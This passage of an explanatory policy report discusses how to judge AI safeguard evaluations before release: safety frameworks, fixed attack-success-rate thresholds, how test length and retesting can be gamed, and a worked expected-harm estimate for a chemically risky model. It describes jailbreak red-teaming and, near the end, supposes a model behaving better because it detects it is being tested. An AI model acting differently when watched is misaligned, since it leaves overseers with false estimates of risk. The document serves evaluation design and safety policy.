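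Laws like these make the wording of company frameworks more important. If a law enforces only what a company has promised, a vague promise, such as one to minimise risk "sufficiently", is hard to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria to find out what each one commits the company to.

Other governments' guidance is mostly voluntary. In the US, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a draft published for comment. In the UK, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explicitly avoids setting requirements, though its work could later inform formal standards. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists safety evidence before release, independent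 verification and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases among the gaps in current regulation.

### Should there be a fixed threshold?

A fixed limit, such as "no release if the ASR is above 1%", would be much clearer than these standards. Outsiders could check whether a company had kept to it, and managers could not quietly reinterpret it just before a launch. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that thresholds based on measured effectiveness would make release decisions more transparent.

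The main objection is that the result depends on the tester's effort, so a company that chooses the length of the test can largely determine whether its model passes. Suppose a rule allows release if red-teamers find no universal jailbreak, and finding one takes them 200 hours on average. If their chance of success is the same in every hour, the model has a 95% chance of passing a ten-hour test, a 61% chance of passing a 100-hour test and less than a 1% chance of passing a 1,000-hour test.

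The company can also repeat a test it fails. Suppose it responds to a failed 100-hour test by blocking only the jailbreak that the testers found and testing again. If the model is otherwise as easy to break as before, the company has about an 85% chance of passing at least one of the two tests.

A standard test solves part of this problem by giving every model the same attacks. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats ordinary safety and jailbreak resistance as separate properties, and its previous version measured both by running the same prompts with and without known jailbreak techniques. But the more a release depends on a particular test, the more reason developers have to train on it. Timm and colleagues suggest generating millions of prompts from their published attack categories to help developers improve their safeguards. That would probably make models safer, but it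 would also make a later 0% on similar attacks less informative.

Timm and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by using their standard only to identify weak safeguards, not to certify strong ones. A fixed threshold seems most useful as a reason to refuse a release, because tuning a safeguard to the test can produce a false pass much more easily than a false failure.

Clymer and colleagues set the threshold on expected harm instead of the ASR. Expected harm is closer to what a government or the public cares about, but calculating it depends on uncertain estimates of how many attackers exist and how long they persist. Very cautious estimates could produce so many false warnings that people stop taking the warnings seriously. GovAI proposes composite "safeguard levels" that would combine several kinds of evidence for each version of a product, since one model may have different safeguards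 on different platforms. Someone would still have to decide which level is high enough.

If a regulator wants an attack success rate threshold for release, it should at least set the minimum red-teaming effort in advance, let outsiders choose the attacks, and count every failed test as well as the final pass.

### A release decision after a 0% result

Suppose a company wants to release a hosted model that could, without safeguards, help a novice carry out a chemical attack. Outside red-teamers spend 3,000 hours on it, including the time added for bans, and find no universal jailbreak. They test it with the filter settings planned for launch, and their attacks break an older model. The company has promised not to release any model it expects to cause more than two additional attacks per century.

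With invented numbers, the reasoning might go as follows:

1. By the rule of three, finding a universal jailbreak takes at least 1,000 hours on average, with 95% confidence.
2. Experts expect 50 novices to try each year and to give up after 100 hours. At most 9.5% of them, or about 4.8 a year, would find a jailbreak in that time.
3. A jailbroken model raises a novice's chance of carrying out an attack from 0.01% to 0.2%. The model therefore adds at most about 0.9 attacks per century, compared with 9.5 if it had no safeguards.

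The estimate is less than half the limit, so the company could justify the release. The table shows how the estimate changes if some assumptions are wrong.

| What is different | Additional attacks per century | Within the limit of 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | Yes |
| The judge missed half the working jailbreaks | 1.7 | Yes |
| A universal jailbreak is public for one month each year | 1.6 | Yes |
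| Both of the above | 2.4 | No |
| A universal jailbreak is public for three months each year | 3.1 | No |
| Attackers find jailbreaks five times as fast as the red team | 3.7 | No |
| 150 novices try each year | 2.7 | No |
| A jailbroken model raises the chance of an attack to 0.5% | 2.3 | No |

Another 3,000 hours of red-teaming without a jailbreak would roughly halve the first estimate, but wouldn't help estimate how many novices will try or how much a jailbroken model helps them. The calculation also leaves out narrower jailbreaks, more capable attackers and any other route to harm. If the model behaved better because it detected that it was being tested, the overall estimate could be far too low.

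Repair time is the factor the company controls most. The estimates for a public jailbreak are probably somewhat too high, because most novices could not finish an attack in a month. They still show why a slow repair could break the company's promise. Clymer and colleagues suggest practising repairs before launch. If the company can't block a new jailbreak within a month in a drill, it should delay the release despite the 0% attack success rate.
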